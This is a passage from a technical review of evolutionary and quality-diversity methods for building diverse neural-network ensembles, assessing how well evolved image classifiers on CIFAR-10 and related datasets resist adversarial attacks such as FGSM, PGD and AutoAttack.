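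The predictor's inputs also limit what the search can find. Its only inputs are the two architectures, so the search cannot detect differences in error that come from random starts, training data or the use of adversarial training.

Even with the full-sized search, forty networks together reached only about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary ResNet-18 copies that Ravikumar and colleagues trained averaged 93.4% each.

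### MAP-Elites

Novelty search needs only a distance. MAP-Elites needs descriptors, which are properties that the designer can measure on a single candidate, and it combines them with an ordinary measure of performance. Mouret and Clune illustrate it with robots, where the algorithm looks for the fastest robot of every combination of height and weight. For classifiers, the steps are:

1. Choose a performance measure, such as accuracy on validation images, and a few descriptors, such as the number of layers and the size of the largest layer.
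2. Divide the range of each descriptor into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, so four depths and five sizes make twenty cells.
3. Create some random networks, train them and put each one in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two land in the same cell, keep the more accurate.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its network by mutation, or by crossover with a network from another cell.
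5. Train the child and measure its accuracy and descriptors. If its cell is empty or holds a less accurate network, the child moves in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the computing budget runs out.

Each child is placed in the cell that matches its own descriptors, which may be far from its parent's cell. If mutating a two-layer network with 85% accuracy produces a three-layer child, the child competes with the best three-layer network and the parent stays in its cell. Four-layer networks may reach 92%, but they can never displace the two-layer one. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching each one separately, apparently because good solutions for one cell often descend from solutions in another.

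Some cells may stay empty, either because no network fits them or because the search never finds one. The networks in the filled cells are different by definition, "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space" (Mouret and Clune).

### Ensembles from a grid of architectures

WILDA (wide learning of diverse architectures) builds classifiers from such a grid. In *WILDA*, Cardoso, Hart and colleagues divided the grid into 48 cells using three descriptors: the number of convolutional layers (one or two), the number of dense layers (two to four) and the size of the largest dense layer. Eight computers each filled their own grid, starting from twenty random networks and making three children in each of thirty rounds. Every network trained on a random fifth of the data.

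WILDA then merged the eight grids. It took 100 numbers from each network's last hidden layer and trained a new network with a single hidden layer to classify images from all the numbers together, rather than averaging the networks' answers or taking a vote. The full procedure took about 50 minutes.

| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network found during the search | 98.99% | 64.6% |
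| WILDA, up to 48 networks with different architectures | 99.18% | 69.8% |
| Ensemble of copies of the best architecture | 98.69% | 62.8% |
| Ensemble of copies of the worst architecture | 97.82% | 55.7% |

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that different architectures make different errors, which improves the ensemble. The third row is odd because an ensemble normally does better than one of its members. They suggest that copies of one architecture reinforce each other's mistakes, or that their way of combining features is the cause. They also note that the copies trained on different samples of the data, while the single network trained on all of it.

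The evolved ensemble could also have benefited from selection. Its members had beaten other networks, often several, for their cells, and the paper describes no such selection among the copies. The paper also never compares the networks' errors directly, so it infers the link between architecture and errors from accuracy. These CIFAR-10 classifiers, at 70% accuracy, are too weak to support many conclusions about modern ones.

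In *Creating Diverse Ensembles for Classification with Genetic Programming and Neuro-MAP-Elites*, Nickerson, Kolokolova and Hu (2022) used genetic programming to evolve small programs as classifiers instead of networks. They used MAP-Elites to keep the population of programs diverse enough to serve as an ensemble. This work followed the 2021 conference paper *Principled quality diversity for ensemble classifiers using MAP-Elites*.

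### Choosing members from a finished population

The simplest way to choose an ensemble is to take the most accurate networks. Taking one from each cell or species preserves variety instead. The two approaches could be compared in WILDA because its eight grids often held several networks for the same cell. One merging rule kept only the best network in each cell, and the other kept the 48 most accurate regardless of cell. The resulting ensembles had practically identical median accuracy on both datasets. Cardoso and colleagues suspect that the two rules yielded mostly the same networks, or that networks from the same cell were already different enough.

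Greedy forward selection takes into account how the members work together, which neither rule does. It starts with the best network, then repeatedly adds whichever one most lowers the ensemble's loss. Suppose three networks give the correct class of each of three validation images these probabilities.

| Network | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
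| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

The two best networks are A and B, but averaging their probabilities gives a loss of 0.63, which is worse than A alone. Greedy selection takes A first and then C, for a loss of 0.51. C is the weakest of the three, but it correctly classifies examples that A gets wrong, so greedy selection adds it without computing a diversity score.

The greedy search may miss the best combination, but it takes little compute once the networks' predictions are stored. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose ten networks from 400, and the greedy method tries 3,955 combinations.

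A more ambitious approach uses the ensemble's performance during evolution. Horn, Conrad and Deml tried this in *Evolving Ensembles of Neural Networks using Ensemble-Based Fitness Functions*, an undergraduate project that Worcester Polytechnic Institute published without peer review. They evolved networks with NEAT and scored each one by the average performance of a sample of ensembles that included it. In a variant, a network's own performance counted for 90% of its fitness at the start and 10% at the end.

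They compared these fitness scores on a heart-disease dataset with about 300 patients and five possible diagnoses. After evolution, they built ensembles in four ways. The species-based method takes the best network from each species, then the second best from each, and so on.

| Choice of members | Fitness from own performance | Fitness from ensembles joined | Gradual change from one to the other |
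|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.5% | 45.3% | 49.0% |
| Best few | 55.7% | 52.0% | 60.1% |
| Greedy forward selection | 56.7% | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| Species in turn | 54.5% | 50.1% | 55.4% |

Scoring networks only by their ensembles gave worse results. Horn and colleagues suspected from early tests that good networks can disappear in the first generations because they share ensembles with bad ones, so they introduced the gradual change. It performed best, but the standard deviations were mostly around ten points. The ranking is also tentative because only a fifth of the patients were held back for testing, so one patient shifts the score by more than a point and a half.

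Choosing ensemble members by species did no better than taking the best networks, and it did worst when the species were narrowest and most numerous. Greedy selection was near-optimal on the training data but lost that advantage on the test data, which Horn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A defender who selects members by their performance on attacked images also risks overfitting.

The project provides no evidence about large image classifiers. NEAT, which evolves connections one at a time, reached only 9.8% accuracy on MNIST after 24 hours, no better than guessing.

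### Breeding from the current best ensemble

Neural Ensemble Search brings greedy selection into evolution itself and works with networks of a realistic size. In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) point out that earlier automatic methods had varied only depth or width, or used simple fully connected networks. Theirs also varies the operations inside a network and how they connect. It builds on regularised evolution, which removes the oldest network in each round instead of the worst:

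1. Train a population of random architectures, and put a copy of every trained network in a permanent pool.
2. Use greedy forward selection to find a good small ensemble within the population.
3. Pick one of its members at random as the parent and mutate its architecture.
4. Train the child from scratch, add it to the population and the pool, and remove the oldest network from the population.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pool reaches a set size, 400 networks for CIFAR-10.
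6. Use greedy forward selection again, this time on the whole pool, to choose the final ensemble.

A network can therefore become a parent because it complements the others, even if its own accuracy is mediocre. It soon ages out of the population, but it stays in the pool and can still join the final ensemble.

Zaidi and colleagues compared this with ensembles in which every member had the same well-chosen architecture, and with greedy selection from a pool of random architectures. They also measured performance under dataset shift, where changes such as noise or blur make the test images differ from the training images. For those tests, they chose ensembles using validation images with other types of change. The table gives the error rates of ten-member ensembles.

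| Test images | Best ensemble with one architecture | Random pool | Evolved pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 9.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest shift | 41.1% | 38.0% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 30.9% | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, strongest shift | 64.3% | 62.4% | 61.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, unaltered | 37.5% | 37.4% | 37.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, strongest shift | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.2% |

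The mixed ensembles did best in every comparison, mostly by small margins. An evolved pool of networks was little better than a random one. The main benefit of evolution was speed, since in a second search space the evolved pool matched the random pool with about a sixth as many trained networks.

Greedy selection alone doesn't explain the gains. On Tiny-ImageNet, Zaidi and colleagues also trained pools of networks that shared one architecture but had different random starts, and selected ensembles from them in the same way. Ensembles from the evolved pool had a lower loss, even when the search had trained only half as many networks.

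It is less clear whether the gains come from diversity. On CIFAR-10, the evolved ensemble had a normalised disagreement of 0.943, while ten copies of AmoebaNet, an architecture from earlier evolutionary work, had 0.947. The evolved members had a lower average loss, 0.49 against 0.55, so better members seem at least as good an explanation as diversity. Copies of the fixed architecture that random search had found were individually stronger than the evolved members but disagreed less, and their ensemble was worse, so diversity seems the better explanation there.

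The second search space contains 15,625 architectures, all already trained, so Zaidi and colleagues could build an ensemble from three copies of the best one. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, this ensemble had an error of 7.2%, against 7.6% for the evolved ensemble. Under the strongest shift, its error was 46.3%, against 33.0% for the evolved ensemble. But three copies of an architecture found by random search had an error of only 37.1%, apparently because they had picked that architecture using shifted images. Using shifted images to choose the architecture may therefore account for more than half of the gap between the first ensemble and the evolved one.

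An ensemble that is robust to shifts such as heavy noise or blur can still fail under an attack too faint to see. The attacker computes the perturbation from a network's gradient, whereas noise and blur do not depend on the network. Suppose a network's input gradient has entries of equal magnitude for all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. A gradient-sign attack moves every value in the direction that raises the loss. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect is $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.8%, of the attack's.

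### Different cells, same weaknesses

A MAP-Elites grid that uses depth and width as descriptors can be full without containing any useful diversity. Inserting a layer that passes its input on unchanged moves an accurate two-layer network into a three-layer cell, and adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero moves it into a cell for wider networks. Repeating these changes fills every cell for networks at least as deep and wide as the original. All the networks have the same clean accuracy and fail on exactly the same altered images, but MAP-Elites does not remove any of them for being redundant, because networks in different cells never compete.

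Real searches train their networks, so exact copies are unlikely, but there are reasons to expect something similar. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) argues that high-performing solutions have much in common, even when they behave differently. The best solutions from all the cells are therefore likely to lie close together in the space of designs. Unless the relation between design and behaviour is linear, widely spread behaviours need not come from widely spread designs.

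For image classifiers, competition within each cell may also work against diversity. Networks compete on clean accuracy, and if Ilyas and colleagues are right, part of that accuracy comes from predictive but fragile features. Selection in every cell would then favour networks that use the same fragile features. Horn and colleagues had a similar impression of their networks, which seemed to reach similar solutions despite different structures, but they didn't test this directly.

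There is some evidence that architecture matters. Zaidi and colleagues trained five architectures from twenty random starts each, and the networks' predictions on CIFAR-10 test images clustered by architecture. But a single mutation usually produced a child with predictions close to its parent's. Both comparisons used unaltered images, though, and strong transfer attacks succeed between architectures that differ much more than those in WILDA's grid.

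### What a descriptor based on vulnerability would need

The natural remedy is to describe networks by the attacks that fool them. Novelty search could do this with few changes, by computing the error distance on attacked images instead of ordinary ones. MAP-Elites is harder to adapt because it has to place each network in a cell without comparing it to the others, but whether an attack transfers depends on two networks. One solution is to create a fixed set of attacked images in advance, using a few surrogate networks, and record how each candidate classifies them.

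The descriptor should depend on which images fool the network as well as how many. Suppose one network fails on 10% of one group of attacked images and 60% of another group of equal size, while a second network does the reverse. Both fail on 35% overall, so a descriptor based on the total would put them in the same cell and delete one, although they complement each other well. Recording the failure rate for each group separately keeps both networks, but the grid grows quickly. Three levels of failure for each of four groups make 81 cells, and for ten groups they make 59,049, which is far too many to fill with separately trained networks.

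Many of these cells would hold networks that are useless in an ensemble. For example, MAP-Elites would look for the best network that fails on 60% of every group, because that combination has a cell too. Such networks might be useful as parents, but they have to be left out of the final ensemble, for instance by greedy selection on attacked validation images.

Gradient masking does little harm to such a descriptor, because the images come from other networks and the candidate's own gradients play no part.

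Cardoso and colleagues predict errors from architecture. Predicting vulnerability the same way would probably leave out too much, because whether an attack transfers also depends on how each network was trained. Testing the trained network directly may be better, since classifying a thousand stored images takes very little computation compared with training.

Stored images test an ensemble only against an attacker who works on a surrogate. Someone who attacks the whole ensemble makes new images for each combination of members, so greedy selection would have to do the same. Choosing ten members from a pool of 400 would then mean attacking 3,955 trial ensembles. With a thousand images per ensemble and ten steps per image, the attacks would need about 217 million gradient computations on single networks. Training one network for a hundred passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes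 5 million, so the selection would need roughly as much computation as training 43 networks, or about a tenth of the computation used to train the pool. That is manageable, but the chosen ensemble might resist only the attack used to choose it.

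## Evolved and population-trained networks under attack

None of the evolutionary methods described so far was tested against an attacker. Other researchers have included attacks in the fitness score or the training loss, but nearly all of them worked with single networks. Their results still matter for ensembles, because an ensemble's vote fails whenever an attack fools most of its members. Weak tests that mislead a search for one robust network could also mislead a search for a robust ensemble.

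### Networks evolved for accuracy alone

In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) attacked six networks that had no defences. Five were evolved CIFAR-10 networks that other groups had published. One of these came from DENSER, which evolves a sequence of layers along with each layer's settings. The other four came from NSGA-Net, which searches for networks that are accurate and need little computation. The sixth network was WRN-28-10, a large hand-designed network.

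The table shows four of the networks. The attack can change each colour value by up to 8/255, except in the last row, where the perturbation's overall length is at most 0.5.

| Attack | WRN-28-10 | DENSER | NSGA-Net, first version | NSGA-Net, largest small-cell version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 28.9% | 16.4% | 35.1% | 55.1% |
| FGSM, ten random starts | 11.0% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
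| Iterated gradient-sign, 10 steps | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Iterated gradient-sign, 50 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD on overall length, 50 steps, ten starts | 0.08% | 18.1% | 0% | 0.21% |

Under FGSM, the last network looks almost twice as robust as the hand-designed one. The difference disappears under an attack that takes ten smaller steps, so a single-step attack is a poor way to rank undefended networks.

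The exception is DENSER's 18.1% in the last row, which Valentim and colleagues could not explain. The figure fell from 30.8% with ten steps to 21.8% with a hundred, and then to 18.1% with random starts, so a stronger attack might well lower it again. All these attacks use gradients, and testing whether DENSER's network partly masks its gradients would require a gradient-free attack.

Valentim and colleagues also found that applying the perturbation budget after the input is rescaled, instead of before, can make a network look much more robust than it is. The NSGA-Net networks rescale their input, so a perturbation reaches the first layer about four times larger than it was in the picture. When they applied the budget after the rescaling, the last network's score on attacked images rose from 0.21% to 40.05%, because the attack was effectively a quarter of the size. An evolutionary search that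 made this mistake and could also change the scaling would appear to find more robust networks just by increasing the scaling.

### Attacks in the fitness score

If evolution for accuracy doesn't produce robust networks, the fitness score has to account for attacks. Attacking every candidate is slow, so *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) used a fixed set of 2,812 altered CIFAR-10 pictures that had already fooled other classifiers, including an ordinary ResNet and one with adversarial training. In 59% of the pictures the attack had changed only a few pixels, and in the rest it could change every pixel by a small amount. A candidate's fitness was its clean accuracy plus its accuracy on the stored pictures.

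The search started from 25 random networks and built new networks from separate populations of layers and blocks. To maintain variety, each child competed only with the network closest to it in structure. Kotyan and Vargas measured closeness with a "spectrum", a list of ten counts such as the number of blocks, dense layers and connections of each type.

The best evolved network misclassified 18% of the clean test images and 42% of the stored attack images. Two existing search methods were given the same goal. The network found by the first misclassified 25% of the clean images and 75% of the attack images, and the network found by the second misclassified 23% and 82%. Kotyan and Vargas concluded that their architecture was inherently robust and rivalled adversarial training, although it had learned only from clean images.

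That conclusion goes well beyond what the test showed. The same stored pictures were used for both the fitness score and the final test, so the search could adapt to them. All of them had been made by attacking other networks, so the 42% is the result of a transfer attack. Kotyan and Vargas never attacked the evolved network directly, and they don't report how accurately any adversarially trained network classified the same pictures. That comparison would have been awkward anyway, because 541 of the pictures had fooled an adversarially trained ResNet.

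In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) attacked each candidate directly. They used FGSM, knowing that it overestimates robustness, because a stronger attack would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero and left no basis for choosing between them. Any search that trains its candidates on clean images has this problem, since an attack weak enough to distinguish the candidates is too weak to show that any of them is robust.

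The fitness score combines clean accuracy $C$ with $A$, the share of correctly classified images that remain correct after the attack:

$$F_\beta = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{C A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

With $\beta = 4$, clean accuracy dominates the fitness score. The best candidate had $C = 87.5\%$ and $A = 33.3\%$, for a fitness of 0.798. A network with $A = 45\%$ and $C = 80\%$ would have scored only 0.765, so selection would have rejected it despite its resistance to FGSM being almost twelve points higher.

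$A$ covers only images that the network classifies correctly, so a useless network could score well on it. A network that labels nearly every image "cat" is right about a tenth of the time, and may be very hard to fool on the images it gets right. NERO-Net therefore penalises any candidate that assigns more than 90% of images to one class.

The search ran five times, evaluating 400 candidates per run and training each for at most 30 minutes. It started from an NSGA-Net architecture already known to resist FGSM comparatively well. Valentim and colleagues then trained the best evolved architecture and the starting architecture from scratch, ten times each. The attack rows show the mean $A$ at 8/255 over each architecture's ten copies.

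| Attack | Starting architecture, ordinary training | Evolved, ordinary training | Starting architecture, adversarial training | Evolved, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 93.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 39.7% | 47.9% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0% | 0.1% | 50.8% | 44.7% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 47.1% | 40.4% |

Evolution improved accuracy by eight points against the attack used for selection, but made almost no difference against PGD. After adversarial training, the evolved network was less robust than the one the search had started from. Under AutoAttack, the evolved network classified 34% of all test images correctly and the starting network about 40%, counting images misclassified without an attack as errors. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited the starting network better, since the evolved one has eight times as many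 weights, but they have not yet tried other settings.

The evolved network did better when the budget limited the perturbation's overall length, a condition the search never used. After adversarial training, it kept 71.0% accuracy under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, compared with 60.8% for the starting architecture. The difference is large compared with the variation between copies and is the best sign in this experiment that evolution found something useful, though the evolved network's larger size could also explain it.

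In the two-page abstract *ResNet-GA* (2026), Wang, Liao and Liu kept the layout of a 32-layer ResNet and evolved only the number of channels at each stage. They trained each candidate on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They conclude that the evolved networks consistently outperform the standard ones, but their results are more mixed.

| Accuracy under FGSM | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
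| ResNet-44, designed by hand | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| Evolved on clean images | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| Evolved with FGSM images | 22.9% | 28.4% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the gain appeared even when the search used no attack. On Mini-ImageNet, the network evolved with FGSM images was less resistant to FGSM than the hand-designed one. Under SIA, an attack designed for transfer, the CIFAR-10 network evolved with SIA images only matched ResNet-44, at 62.2%. The abstract gives one figure per network, without repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may well be due to chance. It also gives no PGD or AutoAttack results and no perturbation budget.

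Scoring candidates against several attacks could make it harder for a network to succeed by resisting only one weak attack. In *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, Liu and Jin (2021) scored each candidate against four white-box attacks and one transfer attack, and used the combined score as a second objective alongside clean accuracy. The search still produces a single network, and the score does not reward that network for failing on different images from another network.

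### Evolving away from a reference network

In *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021) rewarded networks for differing from a trained reference network. They evolved the networks to resist adversarial images made using the reference. Their approach relies on such images transferring more easily between networks with similar architectures and aligned gradients.

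Evolution changes the architecture, and the training loss changes the gradients. If $f_c$ is the candidate, $f_r$ the reference, $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss and $D$ the training data, each candidate minimises

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_c(x), y),\; \nabla_x \ell(f_r(x), y)\big)$$

The second term, the gradient-misalignment loss, is the average cosine between the two networks' input gradients. It is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions. If $\lambda$ is too large, training mainly reduces this term, and the candidate fails to learn the classes.

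The search on CIFAR-10 works as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-34 as the reference, attack it with PGD on every test image and store the results.
2. Create four or five random architectures that differ clearly in structure.
3. Make two children of each network by applying four or five mutations at once. These add, change or delete blocks of layers and the connections that skip over them.
4. Train each child with the loss above, for 20 passes through the data at first and five more after every ten generations.
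5. Set each child's fitness to its clean accuracy or its accuracy on the stored attack images, whichever is lower.
6. Find the network in the population that is closest to the child in structure. If the child is fitter, it takes that network's place.
7. After 50 generations, train the surviving networks for another 1,000 passes.

Step 6 uses a shorter spectrum than Kotyan and Vargas did. Its five numbers count the convolutional blocks, the pooling blocks, the strided convolutional blocks (which shrink the image), the blocks that add the outputs of two earlier blocks, and the blocks that join them. The spectrum distance is the Euclidean distance between two spectra. Networks with the spectra (6, 2, 1, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 2, 1, 2) are $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, apart, which is too close for step 2, where the minimum is 4.

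The measure does not depend on the order or width of the blocks, so two quite different networks can have a distance of zero. This is tolerable here because the distance only determines which networks compete, as in crowding. The pressure to be different comes from the loss and the attack images.

Scoring a network by the lower of its two accuracies prevents good clean accuracy from making up for poor robustness, as it could in the sum that Kotyan and Vargas used. A child with 80% accuracy on clean images and 50% on attacked ones therefore replaces a neighbour with 84% and 46%. But clean accuracy has no effect on selection as long as it is the higher of the two.

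With four or five networks each producing two children per generation, 50 generations require training 400 to 500 children, or roughly 12,000 to 15,000 passes through the data. Operiano and colleagues consider this a modest amount of computation compared with other evolutionary searches, and consider misalignment less computationally demanding than adversarial training.

The table shows accuracy on clean images and on adversarial images generated using the reference network and four others. The misaligned ResNet-34 has the same architecture as the reference but was trained with the misalignment loss.

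| Source of the images | Reference | Misaligned ResNet-34 | Evolved and misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.4% | 80.8% | 81.1% |
| Reference (ResNet-34) | 23.1% | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 36.8% | 47.4% | 54.0% |
| VGG | 43.0% | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| DenseNet | 36.7% | 48.4% | 53.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 44.2% | 52.5% | 55.1% |

Operiano and colleagues emphasise the second row, where the evolved network beats the reference by 31 points. But the reference's 23.1% is its accuracy under a white-box attack, while the other two networks face a transfer attack, so the 31-point gap compares results from two different kinds of attack. The paper doesn't include the natural baseline, a second ResNet-34 with ordinary training and a different random start.

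The last four rows are a fairer comparison because the images always come from other networks. On these rows, the evolved network leads the ordinary one by 11 to 17 points. Its lead over the misaligned ResNet-34, the part evolution might explain, is 3 to 7 points, down from 11 on the reference's images. Much of the architecture's advantage therefore seems specific to the images used for selection during the search. The remaining advantage is still notable because the search never used attacks made on those four networks.

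It is hard to tell whether evolution was necessary even for this remainder, because Operiano and colleagues did not test an evolved architecture without the misalignment loss, or random architectures with it. They retrained the evolved architecture on the MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) datasets, and it again beat the misaligned ResNet-34 under attack, by 2.6 and 5.3 points. But when they ran a new search with only 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a small hand-designed reference, evolution made almost no difference under attack: the evolved network kept 63.2%, and the reference architecture with misalignment alone kept 63.1%.

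The search also appears to have used the test images, since the stored attacks were altered versions of the test set. This alone shouldn't matter much, because with 10,000 images and a true accuracy near 50%, the luckiest of 500 equally good networks would score only about 1.5 percentage points too high. The larger problem is that the attack never changed, so evolution could adapt to its peculiarities over all 50 generations. In the smaller experiment, FGSM images made on the reference fooled the better of the evolved networks 60.3% of the time, but fooled a second hand-designed network with misalignment only 54.4% of the time. Operiano and colleagues suggest that this happened because the search had used PGD images.

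The attack also seems to have been mild. The undefended reference kept 23.1% accuracy under a white-box attack, whereas ten steps at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all of Valentim and colleagues' networks to almost zero. Operiano and colleagues do not report their attack budget. Their networks were also weak for CIFAR-10, with only about 80% clean accuracy.

In the smaller experiment, the evolved network classified 57.8% of the clean images correctly, but 63.2% of the images perturbed to attack the reference network. Operiano and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and think it is peculiar to small datasets. But the misalignment loss could produce this effect if it pushed the cosine below zero, because a perturbation that raised the reference's loss would then lower the candidate's. In that case, an attacker who knew about the defence could subtract the perturbation from the image instead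 of adding it, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Opposed gradients would be much more useful inside an ensemble. Operiano and colleagues only tested networks one at a time, so they missed the obvious test of combining the reference with one evolved network. Combining several evolved networks is less promising because the loss drives them all away from the same reference but not from each other, so they could easily share weaknesses. Methods that train ensemble members together deal with this by comparing every pair.

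### Ten counter-linked networks

In *Resilience from Diversity*, Jasser and Garibay (2021) trained ten networks together to differ from each other, then sent each query to one of them at random. The attacker knows the weights of all ten but not which one will process a given query.

Their method, counter-linking, acts on the weights of the first layer. A random mask picks about half of the positions in that layer, the same ones in all ten networks. After every ten training steps, the algorithm compares the network in training, number $i$, with another one chosen at random, number $j$. Wherever their weights at a masked position differ by less than a threshold $\delta$, it changes the first network's weight:

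$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (-1)^i \alpha \qquad \text{if } |w_i - w_j| < \delta$$

Weights in odd-numbered networks move down, and those in even-numbered networks move up. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $\delta$ was 0.1. If a weight is 0.30 in network 3 and 0.34 in network 6, network 3's weight drops to −0.20. Ordinary training then continues and may partly undo the change. Jasser and Garibay tracked one weight across the ResNet-18 networks. Its values moved apart only in the early stages, then slowly settled at different levels.

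The rule's effect on attacks is surprising, because the rule acts on fewer than 900 of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights, and distance between weights is a poor measure of how much networks differ. But the networks' input gradients did change. Jasser and Garibay computed the cosine between input gradients for all 45 pairs of networks, and on average it was closer to zero with counter-linking. Attacks transferred least between the pair whose typical cosine was nearest to zero.

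The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for a perturbation size of 8/255. Jasser and Garibay used one randomly chosen network to create each altered image, then tested the image on all ten networks and averaged the results. The average is the accuracy to expect when a randomly chosen network classifies the image.

| Attack | Independent | Counter-linked | Independent, adversarial training | Counter-linked, adversarial training |
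|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.2% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| FGSM | 50.8% | 54.0% | 62.9% | 63.0% |
| PGD | 12.4% | 35.8% | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| Momentum attack | 15.2% | 22.1% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| AutoAttack | 12.2% | 39.8% | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 12.5% | 35.2% | 59.3% | 59.5% |

One test in ten runs an image on the network it was made to fool. If the attack always succeeds in those tests, PGD images fool the other nine networks about 86% of the time when the networks are independent and 60% when they are counter-linked. The 86% figure is close to the 90% that Ravikumar and colleagues measured between ordinary copies of ResNet-18. Counter-linking therefore appears to substantially reduce transfer between networks of the same architecture, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

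The momentum attack, designed to transfer better, removes most of that gain. An attacker who can't tell which network will answer has good reason to use it, so 22.1% is a more realistic figure than 35.8%. It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from counter-linking. Jasser and Garibay first trained the independent networks, then retrained them with counter-linking for another 150 passes, but they don't report results for networks given the extra passes without counter-linking.

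Counter-linking has little practical benefit once the networks are adversarially trained. Adversarial training raised the independent networks' accuracy under PGD from 12.4% to 58.9%. Adding counter-linking raised it by another 0.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The pattern was the same on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where counter-linking raised accuracy under PGD from 35.9% to 54.3% without adversarial training but lowered it from 91.3% to 91.0% with adversarial training. At a budget of 0.4, counter-linking lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under PGD from 39.5% to 32.7%.

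Jasser and Garibay train the same ten networks from start to finish. They call the ten a population but don't evolve them by selection, since no network has a fitness score or reproduces. They also stress that their defence "is not an ensemble method", because only one network answers each query, rather than all ten voting. A majority vote would always be wrong on an image that fools six of the ten and always right on one that fools four, while a randomly chosen network would be right 40% and 60% of the time respectively. The figures above therefore can't be converted into the accuracy of a vote without knowing how many networks each image fooled.

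The last row of the table, for expectation over transformation (EOT), needs particular caution. EOT is the gradient averaging that Croce and Hein used against defences with a random component. If each gradient came from a random one of the ten networks, the attack would in effect target all of them, and its images should fool a random member more often than images made on just one. On MNIST, however, EOT was weaker than plain PGD. The counter-linked networks kept 58.2% under EOT and 54.3% under PGD, and the independent networks kept 40.5% and 35.9%. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks were almost equally strong.

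A likely explanation is that the attack averaged repeated gradients from a single network, which are identical, so averaging them changes nothing. This is consistent with Jasser and Garibay's description of an attacker who makes each image on one randomly chosen network. AutoAttack also did worse than PGD on CIFAR-10, which would be strange for a direct attack but is quite possible when images made on one network have to fool another. One of AutoAttack's components looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate network, and that perturbation may be too small to fool other networks.

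The attacker in these tests knows all the weights, but the results mostly measure how well attacks transfer from one network to another. An attack on all ten networks at once could do more damage, since a perturbation along the sum of their gradients would affect every network even if the gradients were at right angles. Jasser and Garibay list a successful attack on their own model as future work.

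### The missing comparison

To test the proposed defence directly, one would evolve an ensemble for diversity, build a plain averaged ensemble of the same size, and attack both in the same way. A short search of the literature found no study that does this, although several come close, each lacking a different part of the test.

Shu, Chen and colleagues (2021) did not use evolution in *Neural Ensemble Search via Bayesian Sampling*. They considered that the search by Zaidi and colleagues took too much computation because it trains every candidate separately, so they trained a single large network that contains all the candidate architectures. Each training step updates one architecture at random, and any architecture can then be evaluated quickly with weights taken from the large network. The algorithm then estimates which architectures are likely to perform well and samples groups of them.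 One version favours good architectures and leaves variety to chance. The other also favours architectures that differ from one another, with a coefficient that controls how strongly. The group whose averaged outputs have the lowest loss on clean validation images becomes the ensemble.

Shu and colleagues compared their ensembles under attack with plain averaged ones and with the results of random search, which is the right kind of comparison. But they generated the attacks against one randomly chosen member. In a large ensemble, this is a transfer attack on all the other members, so the results don't show what happens when an attack targets the ensemble's average. They also didn't use attacks to choose the members.

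Another project does evolve ensembles with attackers in mind, but for detecting malicious network traffic. Casimiro (2024), in *ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, described this diversity-based defence while it was still under development. His slides set out a search over ensembles of neural networks and decision trees using NSGA-II, a multi-objective genetic algorithm. The search selects for accurate detection, disagreement between members and low computing requirements, and it also chooses between 5 and 49 traffic features for the models to use. His reasoning is that different combinations of features can work equally well while leaving a model open to different attacks. This is more plausible for traffic than for images, because an attacker who has to keep a malicious connection working can't change every feature freely.

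| Study | Evolution | Combined outputs | Plain averaged ensemble for comparison | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only changes such as noise and blur |
| Operiano and colleagues | Yes | No | No | On the reference and four other networks |
| Valentim and colleagues, NERO-Net | Yes | No | No | On the evolved network |
| Jasser and Garibay | No | No, one member answers | No | On one random member |
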